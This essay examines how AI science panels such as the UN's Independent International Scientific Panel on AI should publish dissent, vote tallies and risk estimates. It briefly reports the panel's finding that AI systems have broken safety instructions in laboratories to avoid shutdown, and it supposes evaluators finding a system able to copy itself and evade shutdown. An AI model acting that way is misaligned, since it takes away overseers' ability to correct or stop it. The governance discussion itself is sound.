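A dissent from inside an official panel carries extra authority, which officials can use, as the American dispute over acid rain shows. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe a panel that the Reagan White House set up in 1982 under the physicist William Nierenberg. Most members wanted the government to start cutting sulphur emissions without waiting for complete knowledge. Fred Singer, whom the White House had suggested for the panel, wrote a signed appendix questioning whether controls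 were worth their cost. Congress did not pass controls until 1990.

Singer's appendix probably wasn't the main cause of the delay, because the administration had opposed controls from the start. Oreskes and Conway also report that the White House had the panel's summary reworded to sound less urgent, over the protests of some members. A rule that only the panel can change its summary might have prevented that, but a rule against dissents would not have.

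A panel can make a dissent harder to exploit by publishing how many members share it. A lobbyist can do less with "one of nine members disagrees" than with "members disagree". The panel can also warn readers in advance about misleading uses of the dissent. Gustafson and Rice's review includes two experiments on climate change, with 714 and 2,167 participants, in which portraying scientists as divided made readers underestimate how much the scientists agreed. Warning readers beforehand about such misleading arguments, known as "inoculation", could cancel the effect.

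The tobacco comparison fits AI risk imperfectly. Tobacco companies disputed a finding that almost all relevant specialists came to accept, whereas experts are divided about catastrophic AI risk. A panel that hid its low estimates to keep AI companies from quoting them would mislead governments about the state of knowledge. There are also interested parties on both sides. A company that wants fewer rules can quote members who put the risk at 0.1%, and a group campaigning for a pause in AI development can quote members who put it at 50%.

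### Two headlines

The May 2024 interim text of the Safety Report's first edition acknowledged disputes among experts, and Computer Weekly put them in its headline, *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety*. The article lists extreme risks on which opinions differed, including large-scale unemployment, AI-enabled terrorism and loss of control over AI. It doesn't report how many experts held each view or why, and it leaves out Seoighe's signed objections.

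The report gave no count of members for the journalist to quote, so readers got the disagreement in words without numbers. In van der Bles's experiments, verbal uncertainty did worse than numerical ranges.

Nobody quoted in the article used the disagreement to argue for delay. Marietje Schaake of Stanford University's Cyber Policy Center said that much remained unclear but that public leaders needed to act to reduce present harms and prepare for future ones. The other two people quoted were Bengio, who chaired the report, and the British minister whose government had commissioned it, so neither was likely to call the disagreement a reason to wait. According to the article, the contributors broadly agreed that governments needed to understand AI better.

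The Next Web's article on the UN panel's July 2026 report, *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026), leads with the warning that the window for governing AI is closing. It focuses mainly on the concentration of computing power, with about three-quarters of the capacity behind leading AI supercomputers in the United States and about 15% in China. It does not mention any dispute among the panel's members, the dispute among economists that the panel described at length, or loss of control over AI.

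The coverage of the UN panel carried the clearer message, as defenders of consensus would predict. But these are only two articles, published two years apart in different outlets, about reports with different contents. Their headlines could just as easily differ because of that week's news as because of how each panel handled disagreement. The appearance of unity also didn't last. Within three months, The Straits Times reported contrasting remarks by Bengio and Barral, and Tucker and colleagues had already questioned whose views the report reflected.

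Cautious findings may also reach fewer people. *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion* (Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2024) found, in more than two million posts about research on Twitter, now X, that users shared the more uncertain ones less. An experiment with posts written by a language model gave the same result. Both studies looked at tentative wording, though, and a quarrel between famous scientists might spread widely. The paper also cites research showing that uncivil and moral-emotional posts spread further.

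Most of these studies also concern the public, but a panel's main readers are officials. An official has more time than a newspaper reader and can ask the panel what a split means. Officials may also have a policy to defend, as the Reagan White House did. Small effects on public trust are therefore a poor guide to how a government will respond to a dissent.

### Whether concealment costs more

Supporters of disclosure reply that disagreement usually becomes public eventually, and that a panel loses more trust if it has hidden the disagreement. The best evidence for this comes from experiments on hidden uncertainty.

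Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, asked 328 British adults to imagine a government announcement about a Covid-19 vaccine. Half heard that it was 60% effective, while the rest heard that it was between 50% and 70% effective, with an explanation of why nobody could be more precise. Everyone then read that, according to the best new research, the figure was nearer 40%.

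The two groups trusted the government representative equally before the bad news. Afterwards trust fell in both, but it fell further among people who had heard the confident announcement, by 0.34 standard deviations. The cautious announcement protected trust better even though the new figure fell outside its 50% to 70% range. It differed from the confident one in several ways, including its explanation and words such as "hopefully", so it isn't clear which difference protected trust.

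Dries, McDowell and colleagues, in *When evidence changes*, ran a similar experiment with 800 people. A fictitious health authority announced that a vaccine had no link to heart inflammation, then had to correct itself. The authority lost less trust if it had admitted uncertainty in its first announcement, and explaining the reason for the uncertainty didn't seem to do harm.

Britain's experience with BSE, or mad cow disease, fits these results. In 1989 an advisory working party under the zoologist Richard Southwood judged BSE most unlikely to affect human health, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if this was wrong. Ministers cited the reassurance for years, and the warning was overlooked. In March 1996 the government announced that people had probably caught a fatal disease from BSE. A public inquiry later concluded that the public felt betrayed and that confidence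 in official statements about risk had suffered.

All three cases involve a confident claim that later evidence contradicted, not a panel that hid a split among its members. This matters for AI because a vague consensus statement is very hard to contradict. If a panel writes that AI "may" cause a catastrophe, no result in the next few years will show that it was wrong. The reply is therefore much stronger against a panel that publishes "the chance is below 10%" while concealing four objections than against one that publishes a sentence all its members can accept.

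The 2009 theft of emails from the University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit is closer to a case of hidden disagreement being exposed. The emails showed climate scientists privately discussing how to present their data and deal with critics. Inquiries cleared them of dishonesty, but one criticised their lack of openness. Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues, in *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (2013), found that the affair reduced Americans' trust in scientists, mainly among people with conservative or strongly individualistic views. These people were probably already the most inclined to distrust the scientists, and hostile commentators presented the emails as a scandal, so the effect of the secrecy alone is uncertain.

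Whether publishing a split is better for trust than hiding it depends partly on how likely a hidden split is to be exposed. Suppose that publishing immediately lowers a panel's credibility by 0.08 standard deviations, which is Guo and colleagues' central estimate for disagreement, although they could not distinguish it from zero. Suppose also that a hidden split would lower credibility by an extra 0.34 if exposed, as the confident announcement did in Batteux's experiment. Publishing is then better for trust if the chance of exposure is above about 24%. The two figures come from different experiments on different subjects, so the threshold is only an illustration.

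The chance of exposure is probably much higher than that for an AI panel. Members speak at public events and publish their own research, and some have given estimates to journalists. Their disagreement is therefore already public, and a consensus-only panel keeps private only how many members hold each view and why. The loss from exposing those details would probably be much smaller than 0.34, because few readers would be surprised that the experts disagreed.

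## Matching the form of disclosure to the question a panel is asked

No single form of disclosure suits every kind of question a panel faces. A panel can describe the state of the evidence in prose, but the chance of a catastrophe is a number, issuing an alert about a model is a yes-or-no decision, and advice to governments depends on values as well as facts. The table pairs each question with the form that seems to fit it best.

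| Question | Main form | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| What does the evidence show? | Consensus statement | Dissents attached to single findings |
| How likely is a catastrophe? | Range of estimates | Reasons and cruxes |
| Does this model warrant an alert? | Vote tally | A separate count on each ground for the alert |
| What should governments do? | Signed minority reports | A count for each option |

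A panel has to separate the questions before it can use the table, because reports often mix them. In its executive summary, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that AI systems have broken safety instructions in laboratories to avoid shutdown, and in the next sentence that similar behaviour "may pose challenges" to oversight. Members can check the first claim against published tests, but the second is a forecast, and people who accept the tests could disagree about it completely.

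### What the evidence shows

An agreed text works well for findings about existing research, provided members can attach a dissent to any sentence they reject. An objector can point to a flaw in a study and the others can check it, so the group can often correct the sentence instead of making it vague. Members also risk less by dissenting here than on the other questions. Someone who calls a laboratory test unrealistic may annoy the people who ran it but is unlikely to attract press coverage.

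A vote tally adds little. If 15 of 20 members accept a study and five reject it, readers still don't know whether the study is sound, and governments have a new reason to appoint people who will vote as they want. A range of estimates helps only when the finding is a quantity, such as the rate at which AI agents are becoming able to complete longer tasks. Dissents are more informative. Companies can quote them as if the dissenter had rejected the whole report, but this is harder to do when a dissent is about one sentence.

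The majority can also keep an inconvenient view out of an agreed text. Oxford Martin's *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) recommends that the panel's experts include all credible positions on an issue, partly to show governments how uncertain the science is. It doesn't define "credible". If the experts must agree that a position is credible, the majority can exclude it, but if any one member can insist on including a position, that member could fill pages with eccentric views. A panel could include any position that two members will defend in writing with sources, and state how many members hold it.

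The main weakness of an agreed text is that members can accept every sentence in it and still disagree about which topics deserve space. Tucker and colleagues raised this problem about the UN panel's emphasis on frontier AI. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) argues more broadly that deciding what counts as an opportunity or a risk always involves political assumptions, which the panel's commitment to "balanced" analysis doesn't remove.

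A footnote to a single sentence can't express disagreement about which topics a report should emphasize. Members could instead rank the possible topics privately before drafting begins, and the panel could publish the rankings. Readers could then see whether the emphasis came from most of the members or from a few. The UN panel's members already ranked the working groups they wanted to join, so this would be a small extra task.

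### How likely a catastrophe is

For the probability of a defined catastrophe, a panel should publish every member's estimate anonymously. The other forms leave out too much, because members whose estimates are 0.1% and 50% can sign the same agreed sentence, the result of a vote depends on the threshold, and a dissent represents only the members who write one. Anonymous estimates also put the least pressure on members. Estimates can still be exaggerated or quoted selectively, and publishing all the answers with reasons reduces these problems but doesn't eliminate them.

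Governments would learn more if members also said how a particular discovery would change their estimates. Suppose a safety measure is worth its cost if the risk is above 3%, and nine of the invented panel's 20 members put the risk above that. Suppose also that the five members at 1% say they would move to 4% if independent evaluators found that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown. (They give this a 20% chance and would drop to 0.25% otherwise, which is consistent with their current 1%.) Such a finding would raise the number of members above 3% from nine to at least 14. A minister could decide now to adopt the measure if evaluators report that result, instead of reopening the debate then.

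Many members may have no special insight into the risk of extinction, which is one good reason not to publish their numerical estimates. The UN panel includes physicists, doctors, lawyers and a journalist, and the General Assembly didn't appoint them for their skill at forecasting extinction. Four of the forty hold their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to Oweke. Readers could easily mistake an average of forty such guesses, published under the UN's emblem, for a scientific finding.

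The panel should therefore not present its average as a finding. But hiding the estimates doesn't remove their influence, because the same forty people choose whether to write that a catastrophe "may" happen or "is unlikely". Members could state which risks they have worked on, and the panel could show specialists' estimates separately if there are enough of them to stay anonymous. It could also put the same question to outsiders. In UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary* (2026), Bengio mentioned that the panel might set up a way to consult experts beyond its membership.

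If the estimates prove too unstable to publish, a government can still use the members' reasons and cruxes to decide what evidence to collect.

### Whether a model warrants an alert

A panel deciding whether to send an alert needs a rule that produces an answer by a deadline, as a vote does. Under a consensus rule, one hesitant member could hold up a warning, and a range of estimates would leave the decision to someone else. Dissents are valuable, but mostly after the decision, when the officials who receive the alert want to know why some members disagreed.

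Members voting on a named company may worry about legal action or about losing future access to its models. They should vote at the same time, and the panel could publish the counts with the alert but withhold the names until the case closes. The panel could also publish separate counts on whether the model is dangerous and whether its safeguards fail, so that an official who wanted to ignore a narrow vote, such as 32 to 28, would have to explain which of the two grounds was weak.

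A majority vote can block a justified alert because a missed danger usually does much more harm than a false alarm. Suppose an alert causes 1 unit of harm through investigations and delay, while ignoring a dangerous model causes 20 units, all of which an alert would prevent. An alert is then worth sending if the chance of danger is above 5%. If 24 members of a 60-person panel put the chance at 30% and the other 36 put it at 2%, the alert fails by 36 votes to 24. Yet the average estimate is 13.2%, so if each member is equally likely to be right, the panel should have sent the alert.

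A lower voting threshold would help but would also cause more false alarms. The EU panel can't lower its threshold, because the regulation requires a simple majority of members. But it could collect private estimates before the vote and show them to everyone. Some of the 36 might vote differently after learning that two fifths of their colleagues thought the chance was 30%, especially if the chair reminded them that they were voting on whether to investigate, not whether the model was dangerous.

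The UN panel has no alert procedure, although the UN describes it as an early-warning system. Its nearest equivalent is the thematic brief, which receives less scientific scrutiny than the annual report, according to Oweke. At the launch in July, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why the panel hadn't recommended an international body to analyse models before their release. Bengio replied that making recommendations was not the panel's role.

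### What governments should do

In UN Transcripts' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General*, Bengio explains this limit by saying that policy advice would make the panel's work "very politicized" and damage its ability to provide evidence. The United Nations University (2025) similarly advises scientific consensus bodies to avoid prescribing policy but to produce findings that decision-makers can apply directly.

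That limit is hard to keep. Ressa told the same press conference that the panel provides "the evidence and the options", and somebody has to choose which options to list. In the preliminary report, the panel calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for hosting talks between AI developers, governments and scientists. Most readers would take that as mild advice from a UN body to give the UN a bigger role.

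A panel with a mandate to recommend should list the main options, publish how many members support each, and let members who disagree sign a minority report. A consensus recommendation tends to become something vague like "governments should strengthen oversight", which most governments could accept without changing anything. Estimates of risk can't settle the choice between options because members' values differ, and a tally alone wouldn't show why members voted as they did.

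Signatures matter more for policy advice than for questions of evidence. Readers can check a claim about a study without knowing who made it, but they would judge advice on whether to license AI companies differently if they knew it came from an employee of one. The drawback is that naming members puts the most pressure on them when they give policy advice, because that is where they are most exposed.

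Some members will therefore stay quiet, and a panel can only limit the harm this does. It can let members abstain without explanation and count the abstentions. It can also finish its findings on the evidence before anyone proposes a policy, so that members can't distort the findings to suit a recommendation they already favour.

A panel without a mandate to recommend measures can still state what different beliefs about a risk would justify. Its members might all sign the sentence "a government that puts the risk above 3% has good reason to adopt this measure, if it accepts our estimate of the harm". The minister would still have to decide whether the risk is above 3%, and could consult the members' estimates of the risk on the next page.

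### The plans that others have proposed

The Oxford and Carnegie plans match forms of disclosure to groups of people rather than to questions. In Morse and colleagues' design, 15 to 20 experts would agree on an annual report and send it to a council of 40 member states. Any member could add a dissenting footnote, much as a state can attach a reservation to a treaty. Changing the experts' text would require a two-thirds vote of the council, or 27 states if all of them voted. The design is meant to let governments intervene on matters of broad concern without delaying the annual report.

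Companies and civil society would also each have an advisory council, and each could add a footnote only if its members were unanimous. This is a sensible barrier, because large developers and small firms rarely want the same thing, and a single company couldn't put its objection into a UN report. Governments would know that any footnote had the whole council's support.

But the scientists who write the report would get no footnotes. An expert who disagreed with the draft could try to block consensus or hope that colleagues counted the view as credible. The plan would make a government's objection easier to find than a scientist's, although such a report exists to describe scientific differences. The two-thirds rule also gives large blocs power. Twenty-seven states could rewrite a finding about loss of control, and 14 could block the report's approval. Morse and colleagues make the experts'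 text the default, but they don't explain what happens if approval fails.

In a 2024 paper, Pouget and colleagues proposed two reports and wanted to limit governments' role in only one of them. Governments and scientists would write a broad UN report together over several years, while independent scientists would write an annual report on the risks of the most advanced AI under another host. The independent scientists would take on forecasts and scenarios, which governments could more easily politicise if they helped draft them. The paper, which came from a workshop that Oxford Martin ran with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, has 24 authors and, like the panels' reports, a note that they don't necessarily agree with every point.

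The authors advised against combining the two jobs, because a single process would be too slow for the science and too technical to win governments over. They also warned against linking the reports too closely, since pressure to harmonise findings could compromise the scientists' independence. If the two reports reach different conclusions, governments can see that there is a real disagreement, and editing the reports to agree would hide it.

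The UN then chose a scientist-led panel whose findings governments don't approve, which is close to what the paper had advised against. With the International AI Safety Report still running, there are now two scientist-led reports and no state-driven one. According to Oweke, developing countries asked during the negotiations for a modest channel through which governments could guide the panel, and richer countries opposed it. A government that rejects a finding can object at the Global Dialogue but can't record its objection in the report.

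The UN could give governments that opportunity without letting them change the panel's scientific findings. It could invite states to respond in writing after the panel finishes its report, then publish the responses in a separate volume. Governments would have less influence than Morse and colleagues wanted, but readers would be able to tell a ministry's position from an expert's.

A week after the UN panel's July report, Tucker and colleagues proposed that the panel publish rules on consensus and minority views and present competing scientific positions with the basis for each. They also asked for meeting summaries, records of deliberation, submitted evidence, and the panel's replies to expert feedback. Most of this carries little risk, but publishing records of deliberation could make members conform, as publishing transcripts seems to have done at the Federal Reserve. A panel can explain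 its disagreements without publishing who argued what.

### One procedure for the whole report

Each plan is useful for part of the job, and a panel could combine their best features in six steps.

1. **Fix the form.** Before discussing a question, the panel decides which of the four kinds it is and publishes the form of disclosure, the exact wording and any voting threshold. Otherwise members will choose the form after seeing who is winning. A majority of 11 to 9 would prefer an agreed text, and the nine would suddenly discover the merits of a tally.
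2. **Collect private estimates.** Members give their probabilities and reasons in two private rounds. Somebody outside the panel's secretariat should run this, since the EU panel's secretariat belongs partly to the office that receives its alerts. The UN panel's secretariat sits in a UN office that, as Tucker and colleagues point out, has a policy mandate of its own.
3. **Settle the range, the reasons and the cruxes.** The panel prepares the chart of all the answers, with a short account of why they differ, before it negotiates the main text. Members can correct errors in the account, but nobody can bargain the chart away later in return for a softer sentence.
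4. **Agree the common text.** It covers the evidence and describes the disagreement. If members can't agree on a sentence by the deadline, the majority's version stands, with a count of those who reject it.
5. **Invite dissents.** Members have two weeks to object to particular sentences, signed or unsigned, and state how many colleagues support them. On policy advice, they sign. The majority may reply once, so that readers get an argument about a specific passage.
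6. **Carry everything into the summary.** The chart and every important dissent appear next to the finding they concern, and the dissenters approve the sentence that describes their view.

The summary from the invented panel might then include a passage like this:

> All 20 members agree that no known method guarantees that an AI agent will follow instructions. They disagree about how likely AI is to cause the catastrophe by 2100. Eleven members put the chance at 1% or less, five at 5%, and four at 20% or more. Much of the gap comes from different views on whether companies will detect dangerous abilities before they release a model. In a signed dissent, two members argue that the main text gives too little weight to detection failures.

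This is about 80 words, which a minister could read in half a minute. It is far more informative than "AI may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and all 20 members could accept it as an accurate description of the panel.

The procedure takes time that part-time experts may not have. Bengio told the Assembly that most members of the UN panel attended two or three meetings a week while they were writing the preliminary report. A panel should therefore use all six steps only for the questions on which its members differ most and a government has a decision to make, perhaps three or four in a report. Routine findings need only the common text and the right to object.

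The UN panel still has some time to decide how it will handle dissent. Its next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. The next steps it listed in July include thematic briefs and attention to the outcome of the first Dialogue, but do not mention dissent. Its two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs could write the rules themselves, because the General Assembly left the procedure to them.

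### Hard cases

#### One member far above the rest

Suppose 19 members put the risk at 1% and one puts it at 90%. The average is about 5.5%, and the median is 1%. If a measure is worth adopting when the risk is above 3%, that one member's answer is enough to raise the average past the threshold.

When one of 20 members gives an outlying estimate, the facilitator should first check privately that the member understood the question. If so, the estimate stays on the chart with the member's reason, and the panel reports the average with and without that estimate. A minister can then see that the choice depends on how seriously to take one expert. Assuming the other 19 are right about the risk if the outlier is wrong, the measure is worth adopting once the minister gives the outlier more than about a 2% chance of being right.

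Anonymity is hard to protect here because colleagues will probably guess who said 90%, and so will journalists if the member has spoken in public. The member should see the chart before publication and could ask for a less precise label, such as "above 50%". Most readers would lose little information, since either label shows that somebody on the panel is very alarmed.

#### Government nominees with identical footnotes

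If eight government nominees each submit the same footnote dismissing loss of control as speculative, the panel could print it once as a joint dissent with their names and employers. Repeating the argument wouldn't make it stronger, and eight separate footnotes would make it look as if the nominees had reached the objection independently.

The nominees may sincerely agree, like the signers of any minority report, but they may also have instructions from their governments. The panel can ask each nominee to state whether the view is personal or their government's, which was unclear from Ciarán Seoighe's objections to the Safety Report. It could put official positions in the separate volume of government responses.

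The chart should mix the nominees' private estimates with everyone else's. If the panel published them separately, readers could compare them with the nominees' shared footnote, and a range of 0.1% to 20% would make the footnote look as if it had been written on instruction. Publishing that comparison would embarrass the nominees in front of their employers, and next time they would give false estimates as well.

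#### Two camps with nobody between them

If ten members of a panel put the probability at 0.1% and ten put it at 30%, the mean and the median are both about 15%, and the geometric mean of odds gives about 2%. No member believes either figure. If one member changed sides, the median would jump to 30% or fall to 0.1%.

A panel in this position should publish one page from each camp explaining its view, instead of a combined figure. Each camp should confirm that the other's page describes the disagreement fairly, then name the observation that would most change its own view. The minister can still calculate whether a measure is worth buying. With a threshold of 3%, it is worth buying if the minister thinks the worried camp has more than about a 10% chance of being right.

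Two camps that agree on what divides them have done something useful, even though the common text would be short and some members might feel that they had failed. Ressa told the Assembly that brilliance "makes disagreement more precise", and the panel could publish a precise account of its disagreement instead of blurring it in the drafting.

#### A split that rests on secret company data

Under the EU's rules, only three members of a panel of 60 might see a company's confidential test results. Suppose those three put the chance that a model is dangerous at 60%, while the other 57 put it at 5%. The panel's average would be under 8%, which almost erases the judgement of the only members who saw the evidence.

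The panel should report the two groups separately, at least to the officials who receive the alert. For the public version, Pouget and colleagues suggest trusted intermediaries, such as national AI safety institutes, which could filter, combine and anonymise company data before publication. The institutes could also check whether the three members had read the results correctly. The company should be able to ask for trade secrets to be removed, but not conclusions, and someone outside the company should decide on its requests.

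Even a published count can reveal something about secret data. If outsiders learn that all three people who saw the tests were alarmed, they can infer that the results were bad. The company could fairly complain if the three were wrong, which is a reason to have the institutes check the data first. If the company refuses to let anyone else see the data, the panel should say so in its report, because a company shouldn't be able to keep a warning weak by limiting how many people can confirm it.

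#### An urgent alert

The full procedure takes weeks, and governments sometimes act much faster. In June 2026 a US Department of Commerce directive forced Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days, until the government reversed the directive. Tucker and colleagues criticise the episode as a use of executive discretion without a process set out in law. The UN panel's preliminary report calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to act but may get it too late.

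A panel should write a short version of its procedure for urgent alerts before it needs one. Members might have 48 hours to read the file, give one private estimate with a reason, and vote at the same time. The panel would publish the alert with the vote counts, and dissents could follow within two weeks. It would list members who didn't answer as absent, so that readers don't mistake their silence for approval.

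Part-time experts who vote within two days on a file they have barely read will make mistakes, and a wrong alert could seriously harm a company. To reduce that harm, the alert could lapse after 30 days unless the panel renewed it through the full procedure, with two rounds of estimates and a new vote. The panel would publish both results, even if the second reversed the first, so officials could learn over the years how often the full procedure confirms the panel's urgent alerts.
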